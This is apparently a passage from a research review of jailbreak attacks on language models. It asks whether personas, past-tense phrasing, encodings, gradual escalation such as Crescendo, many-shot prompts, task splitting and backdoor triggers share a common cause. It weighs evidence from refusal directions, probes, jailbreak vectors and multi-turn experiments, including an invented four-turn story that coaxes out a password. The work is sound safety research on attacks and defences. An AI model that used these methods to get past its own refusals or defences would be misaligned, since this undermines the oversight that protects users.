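Wei and colleagues tested both ideas on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. When they told the model to begin with an agreeable phrase, it gave harmful answers to 22% of the requests, compared with 6% when the phrase was "Hello!", a difference of only five requests. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal worked on 25% of the requests, while the reversed rules never worked. Encoded requests worked 34% of the time on GPT-4, but the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly couldn't understand them, so in this case GPT-4's greater ability made it vulnerable.

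The two causes apply to several of the techniques. An order to play a character puts instruction-following in conflict with safety, and past-tense attacks, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion explain them, are a case of mismatched generalization. Escalation could involve either cause, since a refusal is an unlikely continuation of a helpful conversation and safety training may include few such conversations. Wei and colleagues left multi-round attacks as an open question. Task splitting fits neither cause well, because the developer may want the model to give each of the answers. Planted triggers also fit poorly, because the attacker adds a new training objective instead of exploiting a conflict among the developer's own.

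A different explanation proposes a single cause. On this view, a model infers from its input what situation it is in, and each piece of text shifts that inference. The persona account is a special case in which the model infers its own character.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into an equation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 invented exchanges in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions as, for example, a narcissist would. They then measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. They also steered the model's internal state towards the persona. If N is the number of examples and m the strength of the steering, their equation is

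log-odds of answering in character = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

The log-odds of an event with probability p is ln( p / (1 − p) ), which is 0 when p is one half. Here b is the model's initial belief, a is the effect of steering, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α determines how quickly the effect of additional examples shrinks. Suppose b is −4, γ is 2 and α is 0.5, with no steering. Four examples then contribute 2 × √4 = 4 and bring the log-odds to 0, so a fifth makes the persona more likely than not. If steering adds 1, three examples are enough.

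The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour, averaged over five personas. This was a fairly easy test, because the equation has four adjustable numbers and the held-out data differed only in the strength of the steering. The researchers also supplied the examples, so none came from a real conversation with the model.

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied conversations between models. After debates about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When one model tried to persuade another, stated positions changed early, while chosen actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. They measured answers and actions, not internal states, so a model that merely went along with its partner could produce the same figures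 without updating any belief about its situation.

### A small model of the password story

Suppose evidence accumulates over the four-turn story that tries to make a model reveal "heron". Let L be the log-odds that the model complies. L starts at −4, a probability of about 2%, and each turn adds a weight w. The model is more likely than not to comply once L is above 0.

L = −4 + w(1) + w(2) + … + w(t)

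The weights in the table are invented.

| Turn | Weight | L after the turn | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A story about a castle guard | 0.5 | −3.5 | 3% |
| 2. A scene with the secret word left blank | 1.5 | −2 | 12% |
| 3. A forgetful friend | 1 | −1 | 27% |
| 4. The request to fill in the blank | 2 | +1 | 73% |

Real weights can be much larger. In Russinovich and colleagues' swear-word experiment, the effect of including the opening message corresponds to a weight of about 8.5.

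*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalization by combining attack techniques that a language model resists individually. But under the simple additive model, two techniques with weights of 2.5 would each fail alone, at L = −1.5, and succeed together, at L = +1. This would happen even if the combination was no less familiar to the language model than its parts, so researchers could easily misread the success as evidence of mismatched generalization.

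If the weights simply add up, the order of the messages should not matter, because the sum is the same in any order. One long message should also work as well as four turns containing the same material, because the sum doesn't depend on where one message ends and the next begins.

The prediction about order is wrong for this story, because a request to fill in the blank makes no sense before there is a blank. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, note that models often change their predictions when the same examples come in a different order, even when order should make no difference. They argue that models behave like ideal updaters of belief only on average over many orders. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) also found that models violate a condition that exact updating must meet. Belief updating can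 therefore be only an approximate account of what models do.

One fix is to let each weight depend on the turns before it. The request to fill in the blank could then have a weight of 2 after the other scenes and 0 without them. The revised equation fits the story, but it no longer predicts that the order of the turns is irrelevant.

Now suppose somebody has planted a backdoor that makes the model reveal passwords from turn nine onwards. The equation needs one more term:

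L = −4 + w(1) + … + w(t) + 10·g, where g = 1 if t ≥ 9 and 0 otherwise

If the user only makes small talk, which has a weight of 0, L stays at −4 for eight turns and then rises by 10 to +6 at the ninth, which is a probability of 99.8%. The equation still fits, even though the 10 comes from an attacker who tampered with the training and the other weights come from the model's ordinary training. A persona or a false date could also have its own weight. Any probability between 0 and 1 has a log-odds, so with enough conditional weights the equation can fit every technique, whatever causes it to work.

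A shared equation is therefore weak evidence that the techniques have the same cause. Similar success rates are also weak evidence, and Xu and colleagues point out that two attacks with similar rates may need very different defences.

### Tests that could reveal a common cause

Better evidence would be results that are likely if the techniques share a cause but unlikely if their causes are separate. Four tests could produce such results, though each result could also have a less interesting explanation that would need to be ruled out.

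| Test | Result that would suggest a common cause | Another possible reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared internal changes | Reversing the change that one technique makes inside the model also stops the others | Every successful attack ends with the model not refusing |
| Conversion between forms | The same material works equally well as one message and as several turns | Rewriting the attack added something that works by itself |
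| Transfer of defences | Blocking one technique also blocks the others | The model now refuses more requests of every kind |
| Correlated vulnerability | Models that are weak against one technique are weak against the others | Some models are stricter in general |

The test of internal changes could use the design from *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026). For each type of jailbreak, Ball and colleagues measured the average difference it made to the model's internal state at the end of the instruction. They then tried to use the difference for one type to block the others. As a control, they repeated this with a random vector of the same size, because any disturbance might spoil an attack. To cover the techniques in question, researchers would also need to include escalating conversations and planted triggers, and find where in the computation each change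 begins.

The conversion test can use the methods in *M2S* (2025) for turning a multi-turn attack into a single message. It should compare the two formats attack by attack, because average success rates can hide differences. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), the averages were close, but some attacks worked in only one format. Chance alone would produce some mismatches of this kind, so each attack needs repeated attempts in both formats.

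A test of whether defences transfer has to include harmless requests. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack but remained vulnerable to other kinds of attack. It also refused a harmless request presented as role-play, so it had apparently learned to reject the format. A defence that made a model reject every unusual format might stop many techniques without addressing a weakness they share.

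Correlated vulnerability is the hardest of these results to interpret. Let L(i,j) be the log-odds that technique j works on model i. It can be split into three parts:

L(i,j) = s(i) + d(j) + e(i,j)

Here s(i) is model i's general readiness to comply, d(j) is technique j's general strength, and e(i,j) is the remainder. Because s(i) affects every technique, the techniques' success rates will be correlated across models even if each technique exploits a separate weakness. Evidence of a shared weakness therefore has to come from the remainders. An example would be if models that are more vulnerable to escalation than their general readiness to comply predicts are also more vulnerable to personas than it predicts.

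Models differ greatly in general strictness. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks with a method designed for human exams, whose equation is much like the one for the password story. Across 134 models, a single factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted poorly, while three factors explained 77%. They call one of the three "refusal strictness", because models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse more of the harmless requests that only sounded harmful.

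Other studies disagree about how many factors there are. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds one dominant factor in a set of harmful requests and interprets it as a shared refusal mechanism. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) finds a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks for AI agents and does not infer a common safety factor. The number of factors probably depends on which tests the researchers include. None of these analyses compares attack techniques.

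A model's answers to harmless prompts can help predict how vulnerable it is to jailbreaks. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared answers from models by 24 providers and used the similarities to predict how often jailbreaks would succeed. Answers to harmless prompts were about as useful as answers to a typical category of harmful ones. They suggest that their method picks up a model's general behaviour rather than its weakness to a particular kind of request. They took the attacks from multi-turn conversations but sent only the final message of each, so their results leave out any effect of the earlier turns.

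Chance differences in training also matter. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 base models of one billion parameters, made from 25 sets of training data with three random seeds each. The seed set the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order. They tested the resulting 150 models on about 3,200 jailbreak prompts and measured how closely pairs of models agreed on which prompts avoided a refusal.

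| What the two models shared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training data, but a different seed | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Changing the seed therefore made much more difference than also changing the data. The data mattered more for how often a model failed to refuse, accounting for 49% of the variation in the average rate. Which jailbreaks work on a model thus depends partly on chance in its training, at least in models this small.

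A correlation test can't treat models built on the same base as independent cases. Suppose 8 of the 20 models in a test share a base on which escalation and role-play both work unusually well. The two techniques would then look related across all 20, even if they were unrelated in the other 12.

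## Do different techniques change the model's internal states in the same way?

Researchers need access to a model's internal states to compare how techniques change them, so nearly all the evidence comes from small open models. Most of it also concerns single-message jailbreaks. These studies find some overlap between techniques, but also differences that are hard to explain if every attack works in the same way.

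### One refusal direction or several?

Much of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models. For each model, they subtracted the average internal state for 128 harmless instructions from the average for 128 harmful ones. They did this at every layer and at each template token between the request and the reply, which gave them many candidate directions. They kept the one that controlled refusal best on separate examples.

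If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and x is an internal state, then removing the direction means

x ← x − ⟨x, r⟩ r

at every layer and every token. If the projection ⟨x, r⟩ is 4, for example, the rule subtracts 4r and leaves the rest of the state alone. Without this direction, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

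The refusal direction does not account for every refusal. When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 70B to remove it, the model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of test requests without a system prompt, but to 4.4% with its default system prompt. The Qwen models showed no such gap between the two conditions. In some models, a system prompt seems to support refusal through a mechanism that doesn't depend on this direction.

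Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for other directions that control refusal. They trained a direction, rather than averaging states, so that adding it would cause refusals and removing it would prevent them without changing answers to harmless requests. In the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found sets of such directions, with up to five perpendicular ones in each. Any mixture of these with non-negative weights also controlled refusal.

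Perpendicular directions can still depend on each other. Suppose a state at layer 10 has a projection of 3 on direction r and 2 on a perpendicular direction s. Removing r leaves the projection on s at 2. But if layer 11 adds half of the r projection to s, the projection on s rises to 3.5 when r is present and stays at 2 when it isn't. Wollschläger and colleagues saw effects of this kind, so they looked for directions that met a stricter condition than being perpendicular, and found several where removing one barely changes how strongly another appears at any layer. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together led to more harmful answers, and removing four or more worked better than removing the original averaged direction.

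A text prompt can suppress at least one of these independent directions. The researchers had a program search for strings that would do this, and the strings it found jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This doesn't show that any common jailbreak works by suppressing that direction. The researchers also trained all the directions on the same sample refusals and answers, which may have hidden larger differences.

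*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) partly reconciles these findings. It computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. The directions differed, and the safety-related ones were more like each other than like the rest. Yet steering with any of them had much the same effect on how often the model refused harmful and harmless requests. The paper proposes that all refusals use a common core of internal features, while features specific to each kind shape the style of the refusal.

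*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that jailbreak prompts make a model's state less similar to its refusal direction, which suggests that the prompts change the model in a similar way. But if a model has several independent refusal directions, two attacks could both prevent a refusal while suppressing different ones. A study that tracks only one direction could miss the difference.

### Recognising harm without refusing

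A model can also represent a request as harmful and still answer it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) compared internal states at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply. At the end of the request, the states for harmful requests that the model went on to answer still grouped with those for other harmful requests. Just before the reply, they grouped with those for harmless requests that the model accepted.

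The paper's best evidence comes from a test that separates judging harm from refusing. The researchers added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. The correct reply to a harmful request was therefore a word that usually begins a helpful answer. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The refusal direction seems to control whether the model declines, without changing whether it judges the request harmful.

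Jailbreaks in the same study lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed high for some of them. *HARC* tracked both signals across three attacks: the DAN persona; PAIR, in which a second model rewrites the request until the target complies; and CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code. The table shows the results for a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

| Prompt | Harmfulness signal before the reply | Refusal signal before the reply | Both signals during the reply |
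|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active | Strong |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| PAIR | Suppressed | Active | Strong |
| CodeAttack | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |
| Harmless request | Inactive | Inactive | Weak |

The attacks have three different effects on the model's internal state before it replies. The PAIR row is especially odd because the model answers even though its refusal signal is active. This also contradicts the paper's summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Perhaps PAIR suppresses one of the other refusal directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found, or perhaps a single measurement before the reply doesn't capture the model's decision to answer.

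The attacks' internal effects look more alike once the model starts writing. Suppressed harmfulness signals return, most strongly for PAIR, so the model seems to register the content as harmful while producing it. The refusal signal also becomes active for DAN and PAIR, but apparently too late to stop the reply.

The result also depends on which layer is measured. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are hard to tell apart around layer 12 of 32 and almost perpendicular at layer 27. A researcher who measured only the earlier layer might conclude that DAN and PAIR change the same thing.

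In a related attack, the attacker writes the start of the model's reply and forces the model to continue from there. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) studied this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model. A monitor that read the harmfulness signal caught every harmful request under attack and flagged no harmless ones. As with DAN, the signal was present but the model did not act on it. Strengthening the signal was a poor way to restore refusals. The best settings restored them for 71% to 83% of the harmful requests but also made the model refuse 40% to 50% of the harmless ones.

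### Comparing types of jailbreak directly

Ball and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for a shared change. They collected 25 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests, and tested four older open models from the Vicuna, Qwen and MPT families. For each effective type, they calculated a *jailbreak vector*,

v(j) = m(j) − b

where m(j) is the model's average internal state at the end of the requests when they are presented using jailbreak type j, and b is the average for the same requests without a jailbreak. They took both averages at a middle layer. To compare two types, they used the cosine similarity

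cos( v(i), v(j) ) = ⟨v(i), v(j)⟩ / ( |v(i)| × |v(j)| )

which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarities were all positive and mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, even between types as different as a persona and a string of meaningless characters.

A similarity of 0.5 is weaker evidence of overlap than it may appear, because both vectors subtract the same b. Two unrelated vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. But if m(i), m(j) and b are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the cosine of the 60-degree angle at b is exactly 0.5. A similarity of 0.5 between vectors of equal length therefore means that the two types of jailbreak differ from each other as much as each differs from a plain request. The shared part could reflect only that both have moved away from the same starting point,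 as any substantial rewrite would.

The blocking experiment is more informative. For each type, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful jailbreaks that they had not used to calculate the vector. They subtracted vectors from the model's state while it processed these prompts. On average, 0% to 14% of the jailbreaks still worked, depending on the vector and the model. After they subtracted a random vector of the same length, 57% to 71% still worked, and some of the failures were just broken text.

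Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests also worked, producing harmful answers 27% to 93% of the time, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector. This suggests the jailbreak vectors contain something that affects whether the model refuses.

It is less clear that they all contain the same mechanism. Subtracting v(j) is the same as adding b − m(j), and b is the state of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. Subtracting any of these vectors might therefore push the model back towards refusal, regardless of how the jailbreak prevented it. The random vector doesn't control for this. A better control would be a vector calculated from a rewrite that the model still refuses. If subtracting that vector blocked jailbreaks just as well, the transfer between types would be little evidence of how the jailbreaks work.

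Ball and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks work by making a request look less harmful to the model. Most of the effective jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness signal, but larger drops didn't consistently mean higher success rates. In Qwen, a persona called the "evil confidant" lowered the signal comparatively little and still worked 97% of the time. Hiding the request among writing tasks such as poems lowered it a great deal but wasn't especially effective.

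Their main harmfulness measurement could also have picked up refusal, because they took it at the end of the instruction, where Arditi and colleagues had found a refusal signal. They repeated the analysis using an average over the whole request. The pattern was similar in most of the models, but weaker.

The vectors covered personas, forced openings, style rules, and requests cut into pieces within one message. These split requests only superficially resemble task splitting, because the model sees all the pieces and has to join them itself. Ball and colleagues excluded multi-turn attacks and acknowledged that attacks with many examples might work differently.

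### Features that predict success for some attacks only

Ball and colleagues compared the model's internal states under jailbreaks and plain requests, whereas Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. They made 10,800 attempts with 35 attack methods and trained probes to predict from the internal state at the end of the prompt whether each attempt would succeed. On methods in the training data, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for all five models, and over 80% of the time for three of them.

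They then took the ten most successful methods, left one out of the training data at a time, and tested the probe on the missing method. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and the probes often did worse than guessing. But they carried over to new methods much better on the Mistral model, which the paper describes as having had no safety fine-tuning.

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features. That may explain the result, but the probes could also have learned to recognise the method rather than what makes an attempt succeed. Some methods succeed more often than others, so a probe can predict success quite well this way. It would then fail on a method it had never seen, even if all the methods exploited the same weakness. One could rule this out by training the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures from every method.

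The probes evidently picked up features that affect behaviour. When the researchers adjusted the models' states so that a probe would predict a successful attack, harmful answers became more common, and the opposite adjustment made them rarer. Probes that could learn curved boundaries worked better for this than probes limited to a single direction. These results don't show that the features are specific to one kind of attack, and Kirch and colleagues say that universal features might exist in a form their probes could not detect.

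The results from the two groups are compatible. Every jailbreak might move the model away from its usual refusal, as the blocking experiment suggests, but whether the model moves far enough to comply might depend on something that varies by method.

In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) plotted Llama-3.1-8B's internal states under seven families of attack in three dimensions. They found the families in different regions, partly overlapping with harmless prompts. They point out that the plot can't establish whether the attacks share a direction, because three dimensions leave out most of the information in a state that has thousands.

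*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 20 open models on 33 kinds of jailbreak. It measured how similar two models were by checking whether both placed the same harmless prompts close together internally. In the most similar pairs, a prompt that worked strongly on one model usually worked on the other. Training one model to imitate another's harmless answers also made jailbreaks transfer better between them. This suggests that jailbreaks depend on how a model represents text in general, not only on its safety training. Because the study compares models rather than techniques, it doesn't show that different jailbreaks exploit the same part of that representation.

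### Three ways a risky reply can begin

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, looked at how attacks change the first token of the reply. This measures the model's output rather than its internal states, but in more detail than a success rate does. For each prompt, they took the model's 100 most likely first tokens, forced the reply to begin with each one in turn, and sampled 100 continuations. They called a first token risky if a judge found at least half of its continuations harmful.

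They did this for 100 plain harmful requests and the same requests under nine attacks, including a persona, past-tense phrasing and an unusual encoding. When the most likely first token under an attack was risky, they checked how the same token behaved after the plain request and sorted it into one of three categories.

In the password example, suppose a user asks the model directly for the secret word, and the model's likely first words include "Sure" and "The".

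- If "Sure" would mostly lead to the password even after the direct request, an attack that makes the model begin with "Sure" uses a risk that was already there. Zhou and Wang call this *pre-existing risk exploitation*.
- If "The" normally leads to "The password is confidential", but leads to the password after an attack, the same opening has become risky in a new context. They call this *conditional risk activation*.
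- If the attack makes the model begin with "Once", as in a story, and that word was not among the 100 likely openings before, the attack has brought in a new opening. They call this *candidate-set replacement*.

The mixtures were quite different in the three models.

| Model | Risky top openings, out of 900 attacked prompts | Already risky | Risky only after the attack | New opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
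| Gemma 3 12B | 416 | 18.8% | 38.2% | 43.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 209 | 13.4% | 11.0% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67 | 10.4% | 56.7% | 32.8% |

These attacks evidently do more than suppress the usual refusal, since they also change which openings are available and what each opening leads to. If all nine worked by making the model say "Sure" instead of "Sorry", the "already risky" column should be the largest, but it is the smallest for Gemma 3 and Qwen, and nearly the smallest for Gemma 4.

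The differences between the models are harder to interpret. The percentages pool all nine attacks, and each model was vulnerable to a different set. On Gemma 4, for example, requests written in a student's style or in the past tense were much more effective than the other attacks, so the 75.6% may reflect those two attacks more than the model itself. Qwen's 56.7% comes from only 38 cases. Zhou and Wang treat the categories as observations, not causes, and two attacks in the same category could change quite different things inside the model.

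Even without an attack, a model that reliably refuses a request can answer it if its response starts with an unusual word. For 68.1% of the plain requests where Gemma 4's most likely opening never led to a harmful continuation, at least one of the other 99 openings was risky. The figure was 53.1% for Gemma 3 and 34.5% for Qwen. These risky openings may help explain why so many different techniques work.

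### Inside a Crescendo conversation

*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* examines Crescendo, a multi-turn attack that escalates gradually, using two versions of Llama-3-8B: the ordinary chat model and one protected by *circuit breakers*. This defence retrains a model so that its internal states on harmful text point in a new direction, which disrupts the reply. The researchers carried out five successful attacks by hand on the protected version, then examined how both versions represented the final, harmful reply.

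They trained probes on 2,400 harmful and 2,400 harmless exchanges of one turn each. On similar exchanges that were not in the training data, the probes labelled over 99% of tokens correctly. If r(n) is the final reply and k is the number of most recent turns in the input, including the last one, the measure is

h(k) = tokens of r(n) that the probe labels harmful / all tokens of r(n)

The words of the reply are the same for every k, so any change in h(k) must come from the history.

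As k increased, the share of harmful labels tended to fall. In four of the five conversations, it dropped sharply as soon as the researchers added the second-last turn. With the full history, the representation of the reply was closer to the harmless examples than to the harmful ones. When they replaced the history with a direct request for the same thing, the share of harmful labels rose consistently and substantially. The researchers suggest that each message in a Crescendo attack lacks harmful context, so the model stays in a state typical of harmless conversations until it has produced the forbidden text.

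Moving the history into a single user message hardly changed the readings, but the content of the earlier replies affected them at least sometimes. When the researchers prevented the final reply from drawing on those earlier replies, the share of harmful labels rose considerably in one conversation but hardly changed in some others, where the labels probably depended mostly on the user's messages.

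The study's main weakness is that the probes were trained only on single-turn exchanges. A long history might lower the readings for reasons unrelated to harm, such as its length or informal tone, and the study acknowledges that its results don't show how much of the effect is due to the model's own representation of harmfulness. Putting an unrelated harmless conversation of the same length before the same reply could test this. If the probe also classified the reply as harmless there, Crescendo's gradual approach would not be the cause. Five conversations with two versions of one small model are also a narrow basis for a general claim.

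In *HARC*, the harmfulness signal was strong while the model wrote its reply under DAN and PAIR, but it seems to have stayed weak to the end of the Crescendo conversations. This comparison mixes two versions of Llama and two ways of measuring harm. If a single study found the same difference using one model and one set of probes, that would be good evidence that escalation and role-play work differently.

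The results for circuit breakers are consistent with this. In its developers' tests, the defence reduced the success of various single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. It helped much less in the Crescendo study, in which a program attacked each model 20 times on each of ten harmful goals. There, 54.2% of the attacks on the protected model succeeded, compared with 64.2% on the ordinary one.

The two tests used different requests and judges, so the exact gap is unreliable. The researchers also found that their automated judge did not always follow their definition of success. But judging errors would probably not account for the difference between 3.8% and 54.2%. A more likely explanation is that circuit breakers respond to states resembling the harmful examples in their training data, and that a Crescendo reply doesn't produce one.

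### Backdoors and other missing comparisons

For backdoors, the most useful test would compare a trigger with an ordinary jailbreak in the same model. Su and colleagues come closest to this. They found that triggers and jailbreak prompts activated overlapping internal states, but only after they had trained a bad character into the models. Zhang, Guan and colleagues measured a drop in the refusal signal after their trigger word, but this is weaker evidence because any successful attack might cause such a drop.

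A more direct experiment would compare a model that has a planted trigger with a clean copy of the model. Researchers would send both models the same harmful requests alone, with the trigger, and after an escalating conversation. They could then calculate a vector for each technique and test whether subtracting the escalation vector stops the trigger from working. The clean copy would show how much of the trigger's effect comes from the extra words alone. They would also need the control that the blocking experiment lacked, a vector from a rewrite that both models still refuse.

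Two studies cover time frames, but neither shows whether a request about the past weakens the harmfulness signal, as PAIR does, or leaves it intact and weakens the refusal signal, as DAN does. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a direction that affects a model's choice of tense, but didn't measure refusals. Zhou and Wang included past-tense requests, but looked only at how replies begin. Existing methods could test this, and the attack needs only one message.

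Personas have received much more attention, in the Assistant Axis and in the study that broke role-play prompts into parts, but the second used only single messages. A persona that the user builds up over several turns might therefore be closer to either DAN or Crescendo in its effect on the model's internal states.

Comparing refusal signals may not make much sense for task splitting and corrupted steps, because the requests often contain nothing for the model to refuse.

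## Does success depend on the conversation or on its content and the number of attempts?

Compared with a single request, a five-turn attack sends messages in a certain order, gives the model more text to read before the last one, and gives the attacker more chances to succeed. Any of these differences could explain why multi-turn attacks often work better, and most comparisons change all three at once.

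*AutoAdv* (2025) tests a program that revises its approach after each reply. It reports a success rate of 86% with five turns and 35% with one, and suggests that a long exchange weakens the model's defences. But five independent attempts with a 35% chance each would produce at least one success about 88% of the time (1 − 0.65⁵). Simple repetition would probably achieve less than that, because some requests fail every time, so real attempts at the same request are not independent. Even so, the two figures are not enough to show that the conversation achieved more than five separate attempts would have.

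### Does the order of the messages matter?

Li and colleagues tested order most directly, in experiments accompanying their survey. They first compared three ways of pursuing 100 harmful requests: asking once, rewording the request slightly after each refusal, and escalating in small steps with Weng and colleagues' foot-in-the-door method. The last two each had a limit of ten turns.

| Model | Asking once | Asking repeatedly | Foot-in-the-door |
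|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Repeating the request barely helped, while escalating gradually helped a great deal on all four models. This is good evidence against the idea that any ten turns would work. It is weaker evidence that the number of attempts doesn't matter, because the repeated requests were all made in one conversation, where each refusal stayed in the history and may have made the next more likely. Making the request once in each of ten new conversations would have been a better control.

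The comparison doesn't isolate order either. One history consists largely of refusals and the other of answers, and refusals tend to be short, so the histories may differ in length even with the same number of turns. The escalating attack also included its usual repairs, which rework a message or reply when the model refuses. When Weng and colleagues removed these repairs in their own tests, success fell from 98% to 59% on one Llama model and from 92% to 75% on another. Part of the escalating attack's advantage therefore comes from the repairs.

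A second experiment came closer to varying order alone. Li and colleagues put prepared questions, each labelled with a level of harmfulness, before each of 50 harmful final requests. They arranged the questions in rising order of harmfulness or in random order, or used only mild ones, and kept the number of turns the same.

| Model | Rising order | Mild questions only | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
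| Vicuna-7b | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13b | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |

Li and colleagues write that rising order did best on every model, but the table shows it tied with mild questions on both Vicuna models and with random order on Mistral. On Qwen2 and Gemma, rising order beat random order by only three requests out of 50, which could easily be chance. Llama-3 is the only model on which rising order clearly beat both alternatives.

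The Vicuna results are the most puzzling. Asking the questions in random order made the attack far less successful, but the questions didn't need to get harsher, since mild ones worked just as well. Perhaps a harsh question early on brought a refusal that stayed in the conversation history. Or random order may often have put a mild question just before the final request, leaving too large a jump. Weng and colleagues found that large jumps weakened their attack, but on Vicuna the attack still worked when only mild questions came before the final request.

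"Rising order" also covers very different attacks. Li and colleagues compared seven schedules that reached the same level of harmfulness in four steps without going down, and varied only the size of each step. Final success rates ranged from 20% to 96% on Llama-3 and from 10% to 100% on Qwen2. The worst of these schedules did much worse on Llama-3 than random order did in the other experiment. The sequence evidently matters on some models, but "start mild and escalate" is too simple a rule to describe how.

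### Does more text weaken a model?

Li and colleagues conclude that organisation contributes something beyond the amount of accumulated text, but their table suggests that the text itself also contributes a lot. Averaged over the seven models, mild questions alone succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 89% for rising order and 60% for random order. Subtracting the reported gains from the final rates gives what appears to be the starting rate, which for mild questions is between 0% and 16% on every model except Mistral. If that reading is right, a run of mild questions without escalation produced most of the effect.

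Many-shot jailbreaking, in which a single prompt lists invented examples of compliance, is the strongest evidence for accumulation. Researchers at Anthropic described the attack in 2024 and found that it worked more often as the number of examples grew into the hundreds. Examples and biographical facts had a similar cumulative effect in the persona experiments by Bigelow and colleagues and by Berczi and colleagues.

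The prompts in these experiments accumulate a particular kind of evidence, such as examples of compliance or facts about a person. Unrelated text of the same length would presumably not have the same effect. Many-shot jailbreaking also works without a conversation, so it is at least as much evidence that content matters as that length matters, and it is no evidence that turns matter.

Weng and colleagues varied the number of steps in their attack and found that success rose up to about 9 to 12 steps, then levelled off. Splitting the same escalation into more steps also makes each step smaller and gives the attacker more replies to work with, so the rise may not be due to accumulation alone.

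### Can one message do the work of several?

If the turns themselves matter, putting the same messages into a single prompt should weaken the attack. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this on 537 conversations in which people had jailbroken a model. They took only the user's messages and arranged them as a bulleted list, a numbered list or a list inside code, with an instruction to answer each item in order.

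| Model | Original conversation | The three formats separately | Best of the three formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |

The headline result, that single prompts did up to 17.5 percentage points better than conversations, comes from the last column for GPT-4o. That column compares the best of three single prompts with one conversation, so the single prompts get three chances. Taken separately, all three prompt formats beat the conversation on Mistral and did worse on Llama-3. Neither approach has a consistent advantage, which means that most of these attacks don't depend on separate turns.

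The single prompts may also have produced milder answers on some models. On GPT-4o mini, the share of replies with the highest harmfulness score fell from 31.7% for the conversations to between 15.6% and 22.9% for the three single-prompt formats. The drop was smaller on Llama-3. A success rate that counts every reply above a fairly low threshold hides this difference.

Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about conversation. First, the messages in the "original conversation" condition were fixed in advance, so the attacker could not respond to the model being tested, which is the main thing a live conversation allows. Second, the converted prompt does not remove the influence of the model's own words, because a model that answers a list of questions in order has its earlier answers in context when it reaches the last one. In the password story, a single message could ask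 for all the castle scenes in sequence, and the model would still write the guard's earlier scenes before filling in the blank.

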